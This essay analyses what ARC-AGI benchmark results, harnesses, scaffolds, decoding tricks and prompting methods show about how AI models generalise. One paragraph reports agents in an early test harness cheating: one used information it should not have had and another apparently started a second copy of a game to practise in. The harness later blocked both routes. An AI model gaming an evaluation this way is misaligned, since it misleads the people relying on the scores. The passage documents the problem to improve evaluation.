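| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 77.1% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, a competition entry | – | 91.25% |

Between GPT-4o and o3-preview, OpenAI changed the training method and the amount of test-time compute, and it trained o3-preview on 75% of the public ARC training tasks. We can't tell from the two scores how much each change contributed, so they support a narrower conclusion than the one ARC Prize drew. ARC Prize interpreted the jump as proof that "architecture is everything" and that nobody could have got these results by applying more computing power to GPT-4. But OpenAI had not published o3's design, and ARC Prize acknowledged that it could only speculate about how the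 system worked.

The only clean scaling comparison is between the two o3-preview scores, because the model was the same. With about 172 times as much computing power, it scored 11.8 points higher, or about 1.6 points for each doubling. This is evidence that test-time compute helps on unfamiliar puzzles, but ARC Prize later estimated that the cost per task rose from $26 to $4,560. Similarly, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as models get more time to reason.

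The scores are also imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 83% for the score of 75.7%, and about 80% to 93% for the score of 87.5%. The jump from GPT-4o's 5% is therefore far too large to be chance, but the higher score isn't enough to show that o3-preview's true accuracy was above the prize threshold of 85%. o3-preview also scored seven points higher on the public evaluation tasks than on the semi-private ones, which might indicate overfitting but could easily be chance.

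The model that OpenAI released in April 2025 shows how hard such comparisons are. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium effort. OpenAI had not trained this version directly on ARC, but the fall from 75.7% is hard to attribute to that alone, because this was also a different model with less test-time compute, and OpenAI had adapted it for chat.

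At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned against using this figure, because the tasks that came back first tended to be easier. The score on all 100 tasks would be 30% if every missing answer were wrong and 93% if every one were right. Anyone who reports a scaling curve should count missing answers the same way at every level of effort.

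Sceptics can still point to models without extended reasoning. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, states that the latest of these still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, and attributes this to their only being able to retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. The failure is good evidence that scaling up pretraining was not enough for ARC. It is weaker evidence for the paper's explanation, because the models also had to produce whole grids of digits without writing out any intermediate steps.

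Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another system, with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, learned each puzzle from that puzzle's own examples and scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1. Both are specialised puzzle solvers, which suggests that a moderate ARC score requires neither a large model nor general knowledge.

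Models reached high scores on ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format, much faster than on ARC-AGI-1. The released o3 scored under 3% in April 2025. A copy of ARC Prize's December 2025 results on Longterm Wiki lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, and There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* page puts GPT-5.5 at 85.0% by April 2026. GPT-5.5 also leads ARC-AGI-1 on LLM Stats with 95.0%, close to the 97% and 98% scored by the two people who tested the benchmark's private tasks, so ARC-AGI-1 can measure almost no further improvement.

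In the open competition, the best score on ARC-AGI-2's private set rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%. The entries ran offline, so the private tasks never went to a company's servers. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, by one of the competitors (Frieder, 2026), describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. The system used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on limited hardware. Several agents wrote and tested programs, and another revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many choices in design, inference and training, with no single decisive component.

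These results refute the prediction that systems built on language models could not solve such puzzles. They are much weaker evidence about scaling, because developers changed so much at once. The foundation also suspects that the models were trained densely on similar tasks, and Gemini's use of ARC's colour code shows at least some exposure to ARC. A better test of scaling would compare models of several sizes trained with the same recipe, using private tasks that differ from the public ones to varying degrees. ARC-AGI-3 has private games that differ more from its public ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model had scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness by September 2026, but this is again a result for one product.

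### A decision rule

Before testing, a designer can commit to the following steps:

1. Compare models that learned from the same data and differ only in size. If the larger model had more data, search the additional data for semantic duplicates and measure the distance of each test item again. If nobody outside the company can do this, the conclusion should be about the product and not about scaling.
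2. Test several smaller models on both in-distribution and OOD items, fit a curve on the logit scale, and write down its prediction before testing the largest model. The uncertainty of the curve belongs in the confidence interval for effective robustness.
3. Use at least three kinds of distribution shift and report each separately. An average could hide a result like OPT's 49.7% on PAWS.
4. Divide the items for each shift into bins by their distance from the training data, using a measure that suits the claim. For addition this could be the number of extra digits, which is easier to defend than cosine distance.
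5. Keep the difficulty similar across bins, preferably by matching human scores. Choosing items that one of the compared models fails would distort the result. Taori and colleagues found such a distortion in a set of photographs that a particular classifier had got wrong: weaker models scored near chance on it, and models just above that classifier improved very sharply.

The number of items depends on the smallest gain that would matter. When two models take the same test, let *g* be that gain and *d* the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level, the test needs about

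n = 8d/g²

items. If the models differ on 20% of items, a gain of 10 points requires 160 items and a gain of 5 points requires 640. To find out whether the gain is 10 points smaller in the farthest bin than in the nearest, the designer needs twice as many as for a single 10-point gain, or 320 in each bin. The 80 problems per bin that Chen and colleagues used were too few for this purpose.

Adding test items reduces sampling error but not the variation between training runs, which can be larger. When Boglioni and colleagues trained OPT 30B on MNLI, its accuracy on SNLI averaged 86.8% over three runs, with a spread of 14.2 points. If the claim is about a training method rather than one finished model, the designer should train several models of each size and base the uncertainty interval on the differences between models of the same size.

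The last step is to look at the gain in each bin and fit a straight line through the gains. In this invented example, each bin has 400 items and the models differ on 20% of them:

| | Nearest bin | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest bin | Slope per bin (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C's gain | +12 | +11 | +12 | +10 | +11 | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.1) |
| Model D's gain | +15 | +11 | +6 | +2 | 0 | −3.9 (−5.3 to −2.5) |

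The interval for a single bin is about ±4.4 points, so Model C's gain in the farthest bin is clearly above zero and any decline with distance is small. If its effective robustness is also positive and the search found no duplicates, this counts as evidence that scaling improved OOD generalisation for that shift. If its effective robustness is zero, scaling improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar items, but accuracy on unfamiliar items rose only as much as accuracy on familiar items would predict.

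Model D gained more than model C on the nearest items but showed no measurable gain on the farthest, so its improvement supports the sceptic's view for that shift. If the gain on the farthest items were 4 points, with an interval from about 0 to 8, the result would support neither side. The designer would need about 1,000 items in the farthest bin to detect a gain of that size reliably.

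## When improvement from scaffolding counts as evidence: the ARC-AGI-3 results

A developer can also raise a score by changing the scaffold around a model, without changing the model itself. The best-documented example is ARC-AGI-3, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. The model and the games were the same, so whether the higher score is evidence of generalisation depends on what the second scaffold supplied.

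### The games

The ARC Prize Foundation's own studio made the 135 small games of ARC-AGI-3. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, at each turn, presses a key, undoes a move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. According to the Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". After the first level, random key presses should almost never succeed.

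The Foundation has published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 "fully private" games for its offline competition. It designed the private games to differ from the public ones, so a score on the public games can't substitute for a score on the semi-private games.

It isn't clear which set of games is harder. The paper describes the private games as significantly harder for both people and AI. But according to ARC Prize's current testing policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so scores on the public games should be lower. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the standard harness. These scores fit the paper's description better than the policy's.

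### The scoring formula

The score measures how many actions a model needs compared with people. Let *h* be the human baseline for a level and *a* the number of actions the model takes to complete it. The score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between them doesn't lower the score.

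In official tests, ARC Prize stops a run once the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The model in the second example would therefore stop at 50 actions and score nothing. The Foundation considers this rule's effect negligible, because a level that takes more than five times the human number of actions is worth less than 4%. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a model that runs out of actions on level 2 also loses its chance to score on later levels, which it might have played well.

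Later levels count for more. If a game has *n* levels and the model completes the first *k*, its score for the game is

E = min[(1 + … + k)/(1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + … + k·S_k)/(1 + … + n)]

The first term prevents extra speed on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. A model that completes only the first three levels, using as many actions as a human, scores 6/21, or 29%. A model that completes all six using twice as many actions as a human scores 25%. The scores are similar, but only the second model has worked out the whole game, so a report should also give the share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

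### The human baseline

Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games therefore means that some people finished each one, not that a typical person can finish them all. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't affect the baseline.

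A score of 100% is therefore a higher standard than the average person's performance. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but a figure well below 100% is likely under the scoring rules, because unfinished levels score zero and anyone slower than the median loses points at an increasing rate.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

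At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. These are results on the semi-private games:

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
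| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The early failures were much as sceptics would have predicted. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays with the help of coding agents for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May. The models often identified what a key did but did not turn this into a rule of the game. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions as a result. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character, then failed the second level, where the real rule mattered.

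In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified another cause. After every action, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief visible notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 frames, while the longest public level has a human baseline of 578 actions.

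OpenAI kept the private reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, a method called *compaction*. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gave only the combined effect of the two changes, so we don't know how much each contributed.

Lost reasoning would explain some of the failures in the replays better than others. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, as one would expect if its conclusions were lost after every move. Lost reasoning explains Opus 4.7's mistake about teleporting less well, because the false belief persisted from one level to the next.

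In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both its standard harness and a "provider adapter", which preserves private reasoning between turns and uses compaction:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

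With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. With the standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, perhaps because the model had to work the game out again at each turn. However, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because without it Astra did its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two in the last column mean little. The 99.9% is also the best of six results. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort. Reporting the best of six settings hardly matters here because all six scores are so high, but on a harder test it could considerably exaggerate a model's ability.

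Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra had used the adapter and Sol the standard harness. TNW points out that the fair comparison with the standard harness is 62.7% against 7.8%. The forum user intenex quotes a note from OpenAI estimating that Sol would score about 30% with the adapter. Astra therefore scored about 55 points higher than Sol with the standard harness and, by that estimate, about 70 points higher with the adapter. The adapter added about 37 points to Astra's score and would add about 22 to Sol's.

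TNW's headline is therefore misleading. If the adapter had contained the solutions, Sol should have done well with it too. Astra needed the adapter to reach 99.9%, but a much weaker model could not have reached that score with it.

Other companies' models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 by November, though xAI's Grok 4.7 had scored 10.1% in September. The page does not identify the harness used, and it gives the GPT-6 family 99.95% without mentioning the lower score. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the offline competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system.

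### The failed prediction about action efficiency

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. It reports that this still holds for systems that try moves by brute force, but the best models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics.

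This is strong evidence against the claim that language models need far more experience than people to learn an unfamiliar game. But the score does not adjust for what a model already knew.

The score also leaves out the cost of the model's reasoning. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra learned from less evidence than people did, but it cost much more per game.

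Astra's prior knowledge is harder to assess. Its training data run to April 2026, a month after the benchmark's launch, and OpenAI may have trained it on many similar games. The Foundation suspects that this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. ARC Prize's account of the Astra runs contains no evidence either way.

### Memory, tools and knowledge of the task

Scaffolds can help in at least three ways, and each affects how much credit the model deserves.

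The provider adapter only restores the model's memory of its earlier reasoning. The model still has to explore the game, work out the rules and make a plan. Human testers remember their earlier thoughts too, so restoring memory arguably makes the comparison fairer. One objection is that a good learner should be able to decide what to write down, and the standard harness tests this. Another is that the evaluators can't read the private reasoning they pass back to the model, so they have to trust that the provider's software adds nothing to it.

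*General tools* include a code interpreter, a file system and a command line. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or even a notepad. The tools matter when comparing Astra with people, but Astra still had to work out what the programs should do.

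Tools alone are not enough for a high score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists a general-purpose agent with memory and code execution that scored only 5.2% on the public games in May 2026.

A scaffold can also supply knowledge of the task. In the most extreme case, the Foundation released a "harness" that needs no intelligence and scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

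Most cases are less obvious. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes Sarbloh, a competition entry that runs an open model on a single graphics processor. Before the model sees a frame, a hand-written program lists the objects and works out which areas are enclosed, which places are reachable and which shapes match. It also guesses each object's role in the game, such as the player's character or the goal, and suggests an action to test each guess. The program contains no solutions, but Banwait built a good deal of knowledge about games of this kind into it.

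Sarbloh scored 59.4% in a single pass through the public games and 16.53% on the competition's hidden ones. Banwait's design may suit the public games better, but the time limit and scoring method may also contribute to the gap. The competition allowed nine hours for the whole hidden set, and the public run took over eight hours for 25 games. Banwait also calculated the public score without the extra weight the competition gives later levels.

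In another of Banwait's experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro received only screenshots of a difficult level and used up all its actions without finishing. When Banwait added a briefing on what the objects were and how they worked, the model finished in six actions. Banwait concludes that the model could plan well but had misunderstood what it saw. That may be right, but the briefing also told the model the rules, which players of ARC-AGI-3 are supposed to discover for themselves.

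### What the ablation studies found

An *ablation study* adds or removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of an agent based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All four could keep files and run Python:

- The textual version had to maintain a written description of how the game worked.
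- The executable version also had to write a program that simulated the game.
- The simplification version received regular prompts to make that program simpler and more general.
- The verification version also had a fixed structure for the program, and tools for checking that it reproduced every recorded frame exactly.

Each version played the 25 public games once with each model and level of effort:

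| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The choice of model and effort affected scores more than the choice of version. Every version gained 36 to 42 points between the first row and the last, while the best and worst versions within a row were 5 to 14 points apart. Requiring a simulator lowered GPT-5.5's scores. The verification version always scored highest, but it used roughly two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the textual version.

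With only one run per game, the smaller differences are unreliable. In one game, using GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verification version scored 4.8% and the textual version scored 90.6%. That game alone lowered the verification version's 25-game average by 3.4 points relative to the textual version, which is more than its overall lead of 2.3 points.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of a simulator further, with a harness in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program. The harness checks the program against every past move and can search it for a plan. It then carries out the plan one step at a time and stops as soon as the game differs from the program's prediction. With Claude Fable 5 on the public games, Schema scored 99.2%, while the same model in its ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, scored 58.7%.

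Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Theory in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No stopping after a failed prediction | 52.4% |

Every removal lowered the score by at least 10 points. However, a single game can change a ten-game average by up to 10 points, so the differences may come from just two or three games. The replays give some support to the explanation. In one game level, Opus's plan relied on the false assumption that refuelling stations could be used more than once. Without the rule that stops a plan after a failed prediction, Opus continued for 42 actions after the first sign of the error and ran out of energy.

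GPT-5.6 Sol played the public games at maximum effort in both studies and in OpenAI's own tests, so we can compare several kinds of help for one model:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, old messages summarised (OpenAI) | 38.3% |
| Codex, with notes and code (Zeng and colleagues) | 62.3% |
| Codex, textual version (Rodionov) | 96.0% |
| Schema (Zeng and colleagues) | 96.7% |
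| Codex, verification version (Rodionov) | 98.8% |

Restoring memory raised the score by 25 points, and a coding agent scored another 24 points higher. The most surprising difference is the 34 points between the third and fourth setups, since both used Codex with notes and code.

Prompts may explain much of this. Rodionov's agent was told to maintain a description of the game and, after each lost attempt, to explain what had gone wrong. If it spent many actions on a first level, it was also told that it might be missing a simple visual cue. These prompts don't contain any particular game's rules, but they are advice from someone who has watched agents fail at such games. The agent could also take up to 1,500 actions on each level. Describing a test condition as "a coding agent" is therefore too vague, because it omits the prompts and the action limit.

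The textual version's 96% also limits what we can conclude from Schema. An executable theory may have helped Opus 4.8, but the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well without having to write one.

All these scores come from public games. Zeng and colleagues' main results cover three models, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' stated training cutoffs fall before the launch in March 2026, but the Foundation had released three games in a preview in July 2025. Rodionov warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have been trained on material about the games, and hid the benchmark's name and each game's identity from the agent to reduce the risk.

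Giving an agent tools also creates new ways to cheat. Early versions of Rodionov's harness let an agent identify the game, search the web or start a second copy to practise in without penalty. Rodionov found one clear case of an agent using information it shouldn't have had and one apparent case of an agent starting a second copy. The later harness blocks these ways of cheating, and the study excludes the earlier results.

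### The case for and against harness scores

At launch, the Foundation refused to include harness results on its official leaderboard. It argued that a general intelligence should not need special preparation for a new task, and that every model should get the same prompt to make the comparison fair. It also argued that the benefits of a specially built harness do not carry over to new games.

For the last point, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model search its own history with Python. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. The Foundation called such results "clear evidence" that success on games the builders had seen did not transfer to others.

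The researchers had targeted three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, so TR87 and BP35 were both new to them. By the Foundation's own account, the harness transferred extremely well to TR87 and not at all to BP35. This is a reason to report every game separately, but it does not show that harnesses only help on games their builders have seen. Rodionov's verification agent later completed BP35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the game was not beyond the reach of language models.

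Every test also has a harness. The standard one includes a prompt, a rule about what the model may carry forward and a limit on its history. These choices are the same for every model but affect models differently. OpenAI trains its models on conversations that retain their private reasoning, so a harness that deletes that reasoning puts them in a situation they were not trained for.

OpenAI recommends comparing models under the settings that match ordinary use in ChatGPT and Codex. This is the right way to predict how well a product will work. But each company would bring its own memory system, so a better score might reflect only better software, not a better model. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in settings that suit its models.

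After testing Astra, ARC Prize decided to report scores from both the standard harness and the adapter. It uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to test what a model can do with its provider's own memory features. It still believes that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed with the standard harness. According to Noqta, Chollet would ban harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings available to every customer.

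This boundary is sensible, and outsiders can partly check it by finding out whether a feature was on sale before the test and whether people use it for other work. It does not settle ARC Prize's disagreement with OpenAI about memory, but publishing both scores lets readers choose the one that fits their question.

### Reactions to Astra's result

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's objection that Jensen Huang's announcement of AGI came with "no evidence and no definitions". ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop also thought the evidence was insufficient. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticised what they call "benchmaxxing", rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Their concern is fair for OpenAI's announcement as a whole, since TNW reports that five of its published figures changed after the launch. It applies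 less to ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize published all twelve of Astra's scores.

ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. It had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In a paper that spring, the Foundation also argued that reasoning models could automate a domain only if their training covered it well and it provided exact feedback, and that they had limited ability in new domains. Astra's scores are hard to reconcile with that view, unless OpenAI had trained it on many similar games.

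### A test for scaffolds

A scaffold may raise a score by letting the model use an ability it already has, or by doing part of the task for it. A test designer can require the scaffold to meet three conditions before counting the gain as evidence that the model generalises.

First, a scaffold's developers should finalise its prompts, tools and limits and give the judge a copy before they see the test items. This rules out recorded solutions and most tuning to particular items. We cannot assume that a scaffold built after March 2026 meets this condition on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, because its developers may have already seen them.

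Second, the scaffold should contain no hints about the task. Someone who knows the test items can read its prompts and code, and remove anything that would be useless or false for other kinds of work. For example, they could keep "Keep notes on what you have tried" but would have to remove "look for the object that the player controls". Running a much weaker model with the same scaffold also helps. If the weaker model does nearly as well, the scaffold probably accounts for most of the score. A low score from the weaker model is less informative, because a weak model may fail to use a good hint.

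Third, the scaffold should improve results on unrelated tasks, which the designer should choose in advance. Schema comes closest to meeting this condition. Zeng and colleagues also tested it on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. In the case least favourable to Schema that fits these totals, only Schema won ten of the games and only the basic harness won two. If the two harnesses were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. At maximum effort, the model won 21 games with Schema and 19 with the basic harness, a difference that could easily be chance.

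They also tested Schema on MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms. After 20,673 actions, Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 with Codex. Both results suggest that Schema is useful beyond ARC-AGI-3. But all three benchmarks consist of games whose hidden rules can be described by a short program, and Schema searches for such programs. Better evidence would come from a very different kind of task, such as learning an unfamiliar filing system or negotiating with people whose aims are unknown.

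The comparison also needs equal budgets, or at least a full account of what each condition used. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the provider adapter, so extra computing can't explain the gain. Runs should also stay within the budget limit. ARC Prize's current policy caps each run at $10,000, but Astra's twelve runs in September cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each.

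This is how the main scaffolds compare on the three conditions:

| Scaffold and test | Fixed before its developers saw the items? | Free of task hints? | Helps on unrelated tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replay, public games | No | No, it contains the solutions | No |
| Provider adapter, semi-private games | Yes, as far as is known | Yes, though outsiders can't read the stored reasoning | OpenAI uses it for all kinds of work but gives no comparable scores |
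| Rodionov's textual agent, public games | No | Mostly, but it includes advice on playing | Not tested |
| Schema, public games | Not established | No game rules, but its tools suit games with program-like rules | Yes, on two other kinds of game |
| Sarbloh, hidden competition games | Yes | No, it suggests the likely roles of objects | Not tested |

The adapter's 99.9% is the strongest evidence about a model among these results. The games were private, the help was almost entirely memory, and, if OpenAI's estimate is right, a weaker model with the same help scored far lower. The main remaining doubt is whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. Checking the scaffold can't settle this, because the effects of that training would be in the model's parameters.

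## When search, verifiers, changed decoding and combined methods count as evidence

Some methods raise a model's score without giving it memory, tools or advice. A program can change how tokens are chosen from the model's probabilities, or collect thousands of answers and keep one that passes a check. What a success shows depends on how much of it came from the model rather than the program.

### Changing the first token

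Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. When Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave pretrained models school mathematics questions in a plain question-and-answer format, greedy decoding often produced an answer with no working, and the answer was often wrong. Their alternative, *chain-of-thought decoding*, has four steps:

1. A program takes the ten most likely first tokens of the response.
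2. It continues greedily from each of them, which gives ten responses.
3. It finds the final answer in each response, for instance by taking the last number, and calculates the model's confidence in that answer.
4. It returns the answer with the highest confidence.

The confidence compares the two most likely tokens at each position in the answer:

Δ = average of [p(most likely token) − p(second most likely token)]

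If an answer has two tokens with gaps of 0.9 and 0.7, Δ is 0.8.

In one question, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and the buyer wants 16, so the right answer is $64. Greedy decoding of Google's PaLM-2 Large gave $60, with a Δ of 0.029. When decoding started from the tenth most likely token instead, the model wrote out its working and reached $64, with a Δ of 0.994. Most of the other answers shown were also $60, so a majority vote would probably have chosen the wrong answer.

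On GSM8K, this method raised the accuracy of PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2% and that of the smaller Mistral 7B from 9.9% to 25.1%. The gain depended on how one of the ten responses was chosen. On the first 100 questions, choosing the response with the highest overall probability gave 37%, less than the 44% from greedy decoding, while choosing by confidence in the answer gave 72%.

The procedure changes no parameters and contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have had the ability that produced the extra correct answers. This makes changed decoding a good way to check a claim that a model can't do something. But the ability doesn't necessarily generalise out of distribution, because worked solutions to school problems are common on the web.

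Wang and Zhou's synthetic tasks are more informative on that point, and their gains were mixed. On the hardest arithmetic expressions, accuracy rose only from 0% to 16%. When the model had to track a coin through four possible flips, accuracy rose from 48% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could find correct working when a solution took one or two steps, but struggled with three or more. Wang and Zhou link this to how common such problems are in pretraining, which is close to the sceptics' view.

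*Are LLMs general reasoners?* cites Wang and Zhou's paper right after its example of the altered fish riddle, as a possible answer to such failures. Wang and Zhou tested mathematics, birth years and symbolic puzzles, so their results don't show that a different first token would fix the riddle, though this would be easy to test.

If changed decoding doesn't help, that is weaker evidence, because the program may have searched in the wrong places. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) reports that the top responses often form clusters of very similar wrong solutions. Its method therefore chooses more varied first tokens and goes back to the point where the model's confidence first dips.

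### Breaking a problem into parts

A prompt can also supply a method for solving the task. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) tested this on SCAN's length split, where the test commands need more actions than any command in the training set. Its *least-to-most prompting* uses two prompts. One has eight examples of splitting a command into shorter ones, so that "look around right thrice" becomes "look right", "look around right" and "look around right thrice". The other has 14 examples of translating commands into actions. The model translates the shortest command first, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next command.

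They compared this with standard prompting, which gives only commands and answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, which uses the same 14 translation examples with explanations but doesn't split the command:

| Prompting method | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Chain of thought | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Least-to-most | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

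The examples supplied most of the grammar. Zhou and colleagues write that they intended the 14 translation examples to "fully cover the semantics" of the commands. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, explains that eight splitting examples are enough because SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules.

The prompt also removed much of the distribution shift. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), the length split is hard mainly because its training set has no commands like "walk around left thrice", which need 24 actions. About 80% of the test commands contain this pattern. At least one of the eight splitting examples shows how to break this pattern down.

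Code-davinci-002 scored only 16.2% when chain-of-thought prompting gave it the same translation rules, so the rules were not enough without the splitting. The result also depended on the model, because code-davinci-001 scored 39 points lower than code-davinci-002 when both had the rules and the splitting. The 99.7% is good evidence that a model can accurately apply a short set of rules to new combinations when people supply the rules and the plan, but it doesn't show that the model could have worked out either itself.

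A stricter version would show the model "around" and "thrice" only in separate examples. If the model still scored near 99% on commands that use both, it would have combined them itself.

Zhou and colleagues also asked models to join the last letters of the words in a list. The examples had two or three words, and the test lists had up to 12. On 12-word lists, code-davinci-002 scored 74.0% with least-to-most prompting and 31.8% with chain-of-thought prompting. The least-to-most prompt showed how to extend an answer by one word, so the model only had to repeat that step. Most of its errors were dropped or doubled letters.

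### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Small probabilities grow quickly:

| Chance per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 8,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | almost 100% |
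| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 99.97% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% | 55% |

The average of this quantity over all the problems in a test is *pass@k*. To estimate it for one problem, researchers usually collect *n* answers, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, *c*. The estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

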